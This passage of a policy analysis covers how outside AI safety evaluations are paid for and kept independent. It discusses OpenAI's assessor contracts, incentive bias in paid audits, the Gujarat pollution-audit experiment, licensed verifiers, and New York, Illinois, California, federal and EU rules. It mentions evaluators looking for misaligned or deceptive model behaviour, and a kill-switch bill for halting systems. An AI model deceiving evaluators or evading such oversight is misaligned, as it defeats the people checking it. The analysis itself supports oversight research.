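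The November access is still much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

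The four assessors also have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work may be useful, but a company that helps improve a model is in a poor position to judge it afterwards.

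### OpenAI's October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

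Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It announced the contracts a month later, and Korbak then called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

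Both accounts could be largely true. An employee fired for giving evaluators information without permission would have broken a confidentiality rule and also been fired for communicating with evaluators. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to judge whether OpenAI was protecting secrets or discouraging criticism. The effect on colleagues matters either way, because evaluators learn little from interviews if staff think a candid answer could get them fired.

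### How payment can bias a finding

A developer doesn't have to bribe an evaluator to get a gentler report. The evaluator may simply hope for another contract. Suppose that future work for the developer would earn the evaluator a profit of V, and that an unfavourable report lowers the chance of getting this work from q₀ to q₁. If the evaluator hides a problem, someone will expose it with probability d, at a cost to the evaluator of L. An evaluator that cares only about money will hide the problem if

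(q₀ − q₁)V > dL

If a contract renewal is worth $10 million to an evaluator and reporting a problem lowers the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, reporting it costs the evaluator $4 million on average. If the evaluator would lose $20 million if caught hiding the problem, and the chance of being caught is 10%, hiding it costs only $2 million on average, so the evaluator has a financial incentive to hide it. At a 25% chance of being caught, the average cost of hiding it rises to $5 million, and reporting it becomes cheaper. OpenAI's promise that fees never depend on results doesn't remove this incentive, because the evaluator can collect its full fee and still lose the next contract.

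Bias can also arise even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five groups would estimate the chance of a serious failure at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8%, because they use different methods. A developer that knows their methods can hire the group that will say 2%, and the published figure would then be less than half the five groups' average of 5%.

In financial auditing, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also cites research which found that such incentives systematically push auditors' findings towards what managers want.

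Nobody has measured the same effect among AI evaluators, but METR has published unwelcome findings as an unpaid evaluator. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and wording of the staff survey behind it. In November it criticised Anthropic's August report as well. A paid evaluator might have published the same criticisms. Researchers would have to compare paid and unpaid evaluators on the same models to find out whether payment affects what they report.

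Refusing payment doesn't stop a developer from limiting what an evaluator publishes, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment show. An evaluator can at least tell readers how much such redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Such a statement costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets, so every developer could allow it.

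Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to information that isn't public, according to the summary in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while Level 4 would be strong enough to support treaties between countries. By this standard, an evaluator that refuses a developer's money but sees only what the developer selects can't give much assurance.

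### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives changes their reports comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit regular pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own private auditor, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

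The economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and divided them at random. The 240 plants in the control group kept the existing system. For the other 233, the experiment changed several rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants, about a fifth, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
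- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Repeat measurements in both groups showed that the old system was unreliable. Auditors in the control group reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust from chimneys), but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors were inventing or adjusting figures to make plants pass.

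Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. The largest reductions came from the plants that polluted most, which also faced the greatest risk from the regulator.

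Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so we can't attribute the 80% to central payment alone. The threat of a repeated measurement may account for most of it, and auditors might have been nearly as honest if plants had kept paying them. In the formula above, random assignment makes q₀ and q₁ equal, because a harsh auditor is no less likely to get the next job, while re-checks raise d. Either change can make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting. To find out which matters more, a separate experiment would have to introduce them one at a time.

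AI evaluation also lacks some of the conditions that helped in Gujarat. An engineer can repeat a dust measurement and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluators don't agree on how to measure a model's tendency to deceive. They could still repeat each other's tests on a saved copy of the model, which would catch careless or dishonest work even if the test is imperfect. Truthful reports also made the Gujarat plants cleaner because the state could punish polluters, whereas a developer under a voluntary accord can ignore a truthful report.

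### Competing verifiers and the credit-rating problem

In June 2025 Fathom, a policy non-profit that Andrew Freedman runs, proposed a market of licensed evaluators. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers achieve them. A developer that chose to hire one of these organisations and passed its checks would gain protection from some kinds of legal liability. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

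Freedman argues that the scheme would separate technical facts from political choices, and that competition would reward verifiers for finding better or faster ways to test models that civil servants writing a fixed checklist might miss. He shares the worry about conflicts of interest. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

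The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks the licence wouldn't prevent this. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the proposed verifiers with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into investments and paid agencies to rate their safety. If one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, a bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government approval, as the verifiers would, but strict ratings lost them business immediately, while any penalty for generous ones was years away.

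Conflicts of interest weren't the only cause of the bad ratings, since the agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers might default together. But the comparison is fair for a market in which the developer chooses the verifier. Scholl adds that customers may not correct the problem. People buying a building want strict fire inspections because a fire could destroy their property, but buyers of an AI service may prefer a lightly tested model with more features because most of the harm from an accident would fall on others.

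Freedman's answer is that a verifier that rubber-stamps developers' work can lose its licence and therefore its whole business, whereas an unlicensed evaluator risks only its reputation. This helps if the government is willing to revoke licences, but Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. A government with only three or four capable AI verifiers would have the same problem. A similar proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark is stronger in one respect, because it lets a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer without giving up the developer's fees.

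Scholl also considers assigning verifiers at random and concludes that it would destroy the competition that Freedman relies on. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete for assignments if those with better records received more of them. If re-checks confirmed 90% of one verifier's findings, 60% of another's and 50% of a third's, the government could assign them 45%, 30% and 25% of the work, in proportion to those scores. This would resemble the accuracy payments in Gujarat, though it depends on whether re-checks can distinguish good evaluations from bad ones.

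### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie would stop developers from choosing their own assessors and paying them directly. Each leading company would instead pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million a company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compare it with what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, with advice from industry and civil society.

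Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may record much of the cost as an operating expense. A charge on total compute spending would treat owners and renters more equally. Anthropic spends on compute at a rate of about $22 billion a year, so a 0.05% charge would be about $11 million.

A voluntary fund would also remain partly dependent on its members. If one company supplied a third of the money, it could threaten to leave after a harsh assessment, and the fund's managers would have the same reason to be lenient that an individual evaluator has now. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, should provide the initial money, which makes independent management more important. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of leaving.

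The various designs solve different parts of the problem.

| Design | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays an evaluator it chooses | Money and access arrive quickly | The evaluator wants repeat business |
| Developer chooses among licensed verifiers | Government can exclude the worst | Verifiers still compete to please clients |
| Pooled fund assigns the evaluator | A harsh report doesn't lose the evaluator work | Companies may leave a voluntary fund; access needs separate rules |
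| Philanthropists pay | The evaluator needs no fee from the developer | Donors may have their own aims; access depends on goodwill |
| Government evaluates | No company pays, and the law can require access | Political pressure and limited public salaries |
| Insurer requires an evaluation | The insurer loses money if the report is wrong | Harm above the policy's limit |

Philanthropy has so far supported some of the most independent work, but it is unpredictable. Donors can shift their priorities after a bad year in the markets or a change of leadership, and an evaluator can't easily hire people for five years on a two-year grant. Donors also end up paying for oversight of some of the world's richest companies.

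Public evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, don't need to please a developer to stay in business. But unless a law gives them access, they too depend on the developer's consent. Ministers who want a domestic company to succeed may also put pressure on them. Scholl doubts that any arrangement can fully protect technical findings from politics, and cites vaccines, where clear evidence didn't prevent a political fight.

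Insurers have reason to want accurate reports because they pay when something goes wrong. Brundage expects them to demand evaluations before covering AI developers or businesses that rely heavily on AI. But an insurer with a $100 million policy limit would pay only 1% of the harm from a $10 billion accident, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at very large disasters. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurers can easily price risks that could strike many countries at once, and they want clearer liability laws to support the market.

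More money won't quickly produce more evaluators. Suppose five companies each paid $30 million into a pooled fund, and a researcher costs $500,000 a year. A team like Apollo's, with six people working for four months, would cost $1 million in wages, so the fund could pay for 150 such teams a year. Those teams would need the equivalent of 300 full-time researchers, more than six times METR's staff. Barnes has said that very high pay at AI companies, which are looking for the same people, makes it harder for METR to hire.

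This competition for staff creates a conflict of interest that none of the designs removes. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to treat it leniently now, even if a charity pays the evaluator's salary. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors who work with a single company. Evaluators could also agree to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed, but a long wait would make the job less attractive and worsen the staff shortage.

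Share ownership is an easier problem to fix. A former employee who holds $2 million of a developer's stock would lose $100,000 if an unfavourable report cut the share price by 5%. Koivula and Tlaie warned in 2025 that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so an evaluator can now reasonably require former Anthropic employees to sell theirs before assessing the company, once any restrictions on selling have ended.

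## Which costs do laws place on developers, and which on taxpayers?

New York has passed a compulsory levy that will charge the largest frontier developers for the state office that oversees them, starting on 1 January 2027. Unlike with a voluntary fund, a company can't withdraw after a harsh report. Illinois will make developers hire an auditor every year, while California is setting standards for auditors without requiring developers to use one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make developers pay for audits but leave most of the government's costs to taxpayers.

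| Law or bill | Applies to | Main requirement | Who pays | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports, registration | Developers, including the regulator's costs | Law; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | Developers | Law; audits start in 2028 |
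| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state recognition | Meet the state's criteria | The state sets the criteria; developers pay if they hire an auditor | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Developers pay for audits and registration, taxpayers for most of the rest | In committee; sponsor rewriting it |
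| Great American AI Act (federal) | The federal testing centre, among others | Funding of $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Taxpayers | Not passed |

### New York's charge

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and normally send the state a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

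A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these reports, write rules and publish an annual review from 2028. Large developers must register with it every two years and pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs such as the department's overheads. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither the earlier drafts nor California's comparable law included this charge. New York's taxpayers should therefore pay little for the office, whereas California has to fund similar work from its budget.

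A large developer may not build or run a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its charge. The office can fine it $1,000 a day for missing or false registrations and collect any unpaid charge, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. A fine of $365,000 a year would be small for a company of this size, so the power to collect the charge matters more.

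The clause imposing the charge sets no maximum and doesn't define what the shares should be proportional to. The department therefore has to choose a method, and the possible methods give very different results.

### Dividing a $20 million budget

Suppose the office spends $20 million a year and five developers have to pay for it. With equal shares, each pays $4 million. If the department divides the budget B by revenue instead, a developer with revenue r pays

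B × r / R

where R is the combined revenue of all five. The department would also have to decide which revenue to count. The RAISE Act's $500 million threshold uses the gross revenue of the whole corporate group, which for some developers comes mostly from advertising, shopping or cloud services. In the table, developer A belongs to such a group and the other four sell only AI. All the revenues are invented.

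| Developer | All revenue ($ billion) | AI revenue ($ billion) | Equal shares ($ million) | By all revenue ($ million) | By AI revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Equal shares are simple, but they take 0.4% of E's revenue and only 0.001% of A's. Dividing the budget by total revenue makes A pay four fifths of it because A also sells advertising. Dividing by AI revenue is the fairest of the three methods in this example, but it would lead to accounting disputes, such as how much search revenue to count if A adds an AI model to its search engine.

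A mixed formula could account for the paperwork that every developer creates, whatever its size. If the office divided a quarter of its budget equally among developers and the rest by AI revenue, E would pay about $1.1 million and B $8.5 million.

None of these sums is large for a leading developer. In mid-2026, Anthropic was spending $4 million on compute roughly every hour and a half. The choice of formula matters mainly to companies that have just crossed the threshold. A developer with revenue of $499 million pays nothing, while one with $501 million would owe the full $4 million under equal shares, or 0.8% of its revenue.

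When the budget is fixed, each developer's bill also depends on the other developers. If C stopped building frontier models, B's share by AI revenue would rise from $10 million to $13.3 million, even if nothing about B changed.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois, optional ones in California

New York's legislators originally wanted developers to hire outside auditors as well, but MultiState reports that an amendment removed this requirement. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following their own safety frameworks. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The three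 states' laws are otherwise very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that led to unreliable pollution audits in Gujarat.

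SB 315 sets no price for the audit. A team like Apollo's at OpenAI would cost about $1 million in wages, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. A company could reduce the cost by promising less in its framework, since a short, vague framework takes less time to audit than a detailed one. The state could discourage this by enforcing strict requirements for the framework's contents.

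California's approach costs developers less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. The Act doesn't require developers to hire these organisations, which may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

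The agency has to run working groups, write the criteria, consider applications and keep its rules up to date. SB 813 doesn't appropriate money for this work or charge developers a fee. Unless the state finds other money, the agency will have to pay for it from its existing budget. The cost is probably small, but California's taxpayers would be subsidising a service whose main customers are some of the richest companies in the state.

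Developers may also see little reason to buy the service, because SB 813 doesn't include the protection from lawsuits that Fathom proposed. An audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This is better for injured people, who keep their right to sue.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The registry doesn't by itself require anyone to commission an audit, but it would help customers check who an auditor is and could later support a compulsory system.

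### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines audits like Illinois's with licensed verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the US House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. Each tier in the bill keeps the previous tier's duties and adds more.

| Tier | Threshold | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
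| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Safety framework, annual audit, registration and fee |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Large developers' duties would begin a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. Verifiers would start later, because the government would first have to write the licensing rules and approve at least one verifier able to take on a client. Very large developers would then have up to a year to hire one.

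The annual auditor checks whether a company has done what it promised in its framework, while a verifier also judges whether those promises are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. Under the bill, verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and there is no accepted method for doing this.

A verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not negotiate a milder version before the government saw the original. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the government would receive a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

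Companies in the top tier could afford these duties. Two assessments a year by a team like Apollo's would cost about $2 million in wages, or 0.06% of $3.3 billion in annual development spending. The annual audit could be harder on a company at the bottom of the middle tier, with revenue of about $17 million a year. A $1 million audit would equal 6% of that revenue, though only 0.3% of the company's development spending.

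The bill forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the findings. It doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify it. Verifiers would face stricter conditions. They would have to disclose their sources of money and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

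Developers would still choose their verifiers. The bill includes one remedy similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce or check an earlier one, but this would deter verifiers only if the government used the power regularly.

Another clause, however, would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity would make insurance cheaper and might attract more organisations to a field with few qualified staff. But it would also shift some of the cost of a careless assessment from the verifier to the people harmed, who would have to recover their losses from the developer or bear them themselves.

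The bill's registration fee covers much less than New York's charge. Large developers would pay enough "to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", and the subsection deals only with registration. Maintaining a list of perhaps a dozen companies costs very little. Writing the safety rules, licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and preparing emergency orders would cost far more, and the bill provides no fee for any of it. Under New York's wording, developers would pay for all comparable work. Congress could do the same by replacing "this subsection" with "this Act".

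Emergency orders could be the most expensive part of the bill for a developer. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. The lost sales from a 45-day suspension of a popular model would exceed many years of audit fees, but a well-targeted order would apply only when the expected harm exceeded those lost sales.

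### Who would keep the states' rules

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A court would have to decide whether the word "new" exempts the laws already passed in New York and Illinois. If those laws are not exempt, New York's charge might remain in force but have almost no work left to fund.

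Trahan has since changed direction. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not published the new text by the end of the month. Under such a rule, a developer might have to pay both New York's charge and a federal fee, and undergo audits under both Illinois and federal law. The Illinois law and the federal bill both call for an auditor to check compliance with the developer's framework, so one report could probably serve for both, and the audits need not cost twice as much.

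The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws delay adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which were enacted in 2025, so it provides almost no evidence about whether charging a handful of developers for an office in New York would cost taxpayers money.

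The FRONTIER Act had not passed by December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't agreed to Trahan's changes and that she may proceed without him. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

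Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats voting together would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A federal levy is possible but far from certain. New York's levy begins within weeks.

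### Testing at taxpayers' expense

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the summer bill before losing their majority. That bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

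The proposed budget would greatly increase CAISI's funding. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. METR received more than that in donations the same year. The UK's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, or roughly £1 for each person in Britain, compared with about 30 cents for each American under the proposed CAISI budget.

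Taxpayers in both countries pay for skills that help many people besides developers. A government institute can study how to measure deception and publish a method that every company and regulator can use. A single developer has little reason to pay for work that its competitors can also use. Governments also need staff who understand the technology when they write laws or respond to an attack, even if no developer has a new model to test at the time.

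The case for public money is weaker when an institute spends three weeks checking one company's product before release. The company gets a free test, perhaps useful advice and a government report it can mention to customers. CAISI could charge for these tests and keep using taxes for general research, though fewer companies might then volunteer.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give more of the work to government. Developers would have to build and maintain a way to slow or stop their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. The department would need experts who could quickly judge whether to give that order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million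 in compute to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill was still in committee in late November.

### Drugs, reactors and online platforms

Regulators in other industries already charge the companies they oversee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has collected fees for reviewing medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In the year to September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and about $440,000 a year for each approved product covered by the programme.

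The fees paid for faster reviews. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But the FDA had agreed to deadlines in return for the fees, and deadlines can encourage haste. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the fees, and a legislature can charge fees without setting deadlines. New York's charge comes with no approval deadline because the office doesn't approve models.

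The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. It bills them a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application or inspection, and charges an annual fee of more than $5 million for each large operating reactor. Hourly billing seems fair because the companies that need the most attention pay the most, but it also penalises newcomers for asking questions. Congress responded by cutting the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half from October 2025.

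An AI regulator should be especially careful about hourly billing for incident reports. A developer that had to pay for every hour officials spent on a report would have a reason to decide that a doubtful case didn't need reporting. New York's pooled charge avoids this problem because all the companies share the cost of investigating one company's incident.

The group of payers has also shrunk in the nuclear industry. As reactors closed, the regulator had to spread many of its fixed costs over the ones that remained, so a law passed in 2019 limits the annual fee for operating reactors. Frontier AI has even fewer companies, and if they split the costs equally, a merger between two of them could noticeably raise the others' bills.

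The European Union's levy on online platforms is the closest match to New York's. Since 2023 the European Commission has charged platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The first year's total was about €45 million. The Commission divides the cost mainly by number of users, but no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year. If one provider reaches that limit, the others make up the difference.

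A company that made no profit therefore paid nothing, however many users it had. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with a disproportionate share. The same rule would work badly for AI, because a developer can spend billions on dangerous models for years before it makes a profit.

Meta and TikTok sued the Commission, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023. The court ruled that the Commission should have put its method for counting users in a delegated act, a type of legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block, rather than in decisions addressed to each company. It did not object to charging platforms, and it kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after its judgment became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

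A similar dispute could arise in New York, although European law does not apply there. The legislature left "pro rata" undefined in the clause that creates the charge, and a developer with a large bill would have the money and the motive to challenge an improvised method. The Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the Act. Publishing a formula for consultation before sending the first invoices would cost little and make a successful lawsuit less likely.

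### Should developers pay for their own oversight?

The main argument for a levy is the polluter-pays principle, which holds that those who create a danger should pay to control it. New York would not need an office to oversee frontier models if they did not exist, and it is hard to see why a taxpayer who never uses AI should pay for that office.

New York's charge follows the principle only in part. It covers the cost of oversight, including the people who investigate, but not the cost of the harm a model may do. If B and C have the same revenue, they pay the same even when B takes far more care, so the charge gives neither a reason to improve. A tax on expected harm would give them one, but evaluators can't yet measure that harm well enough to set the tax, so the incentive has to come from liability and penalties.

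A levy can also provide steadier money than an annual vote on taxes. CAISI's proposed funding would run for three years, after which a new Congress could cut it, while New York's charge has no end date. But even fee-funded agencies depend on legislators. During the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025, the FDA could spend fees it had saved but could not accept new drug applications that required a fee. The nuclear regulator needs Congress to approve its budget before it can spend the money it will recover through fees.

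Critics of industry funding worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The risk is greater when companies can negotiate their fees. The FDA's fee programme expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of the next one with industry before Congress votes. New York's developers can't negotiate in this way, because they must pay whatever amount the office determines. They could still lobby for a smaller budget or hire away the office's best staff, but they could also do this if taxpayers funded the office.

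A levy with no limit creates a different risk, since an office that can pass on all its costs has little reason to economise. The legislature could publish the budget each year and limit its growth without giving developers control over it. A fixed limit on the total would be safer than the EU's profit-based limit, which can shift costs between companies for reasons unrelated to supervision.

The effect on smaller companies depends on the threshold as well as the formula. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying the FRONTIER Act to research and development spending lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". Few companies that have spent $1 billion on AI are small by ordinary standards. But the revenue requirement leaves a gap, because a laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing would escape New York's charge and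 the FRONTIER Act's audits, however capable its models were.

Basing the audit requirement on development spending alone would close that gap, since a company that can afford $1 billion of development can afford an audit. Revenue is a better basis for dividing the regulator's costs among companies already selling products. Companies without revenue could pay a modest fixed amount. Similarly, the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application but still reviews the drug.

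## What share of the cost falls on firms that deploy AI?

A hospital that uses AI has to find out whether its tools work on its own patients, even though it owes nothing to New York's new office and needs no auditor under Illinois's law. Suppose a small European company sells software that reads the notes on arriving emergency patients and suggests whom a doctor should see first. The software sends each case to a frontier model, and the company pays the model's developer by the token. The developer, the company and the hospital must each test something different.

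| What needs testing | Example of a fault | Who tests it | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | It helps a user attack a computer network | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer, with donors or taxpayers paying for some outside tests |
| The triage tool | It underrates chest pain in women | The small company and an outside assessor | The small company |
| Its use in the hospital | Nurses stop questioning it on busy nights | The hospital | The hospital, and so taxpayers, insurers or patients |

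A good result in one row doesn't guarantee a good result in another. A model with no dangerous capabilities may still misread a local abbreviation, and an accurate tool may do harm if nobody has time to check it. New versions also add to the cost of testing. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a company that always used the newest version would soon have had to retest.

### Who does what under the EU AI Act

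The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates duties for all three organisations. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information about them to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

The small company is the tool's "provider" because it sells the tool under its own name. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the company has the most duties. It must manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product.

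The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A public hospital must also assess the effect on patients' fundamental rights before first using the tool.

A hospital becomes a provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that set up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hadn't trained the underlying model.

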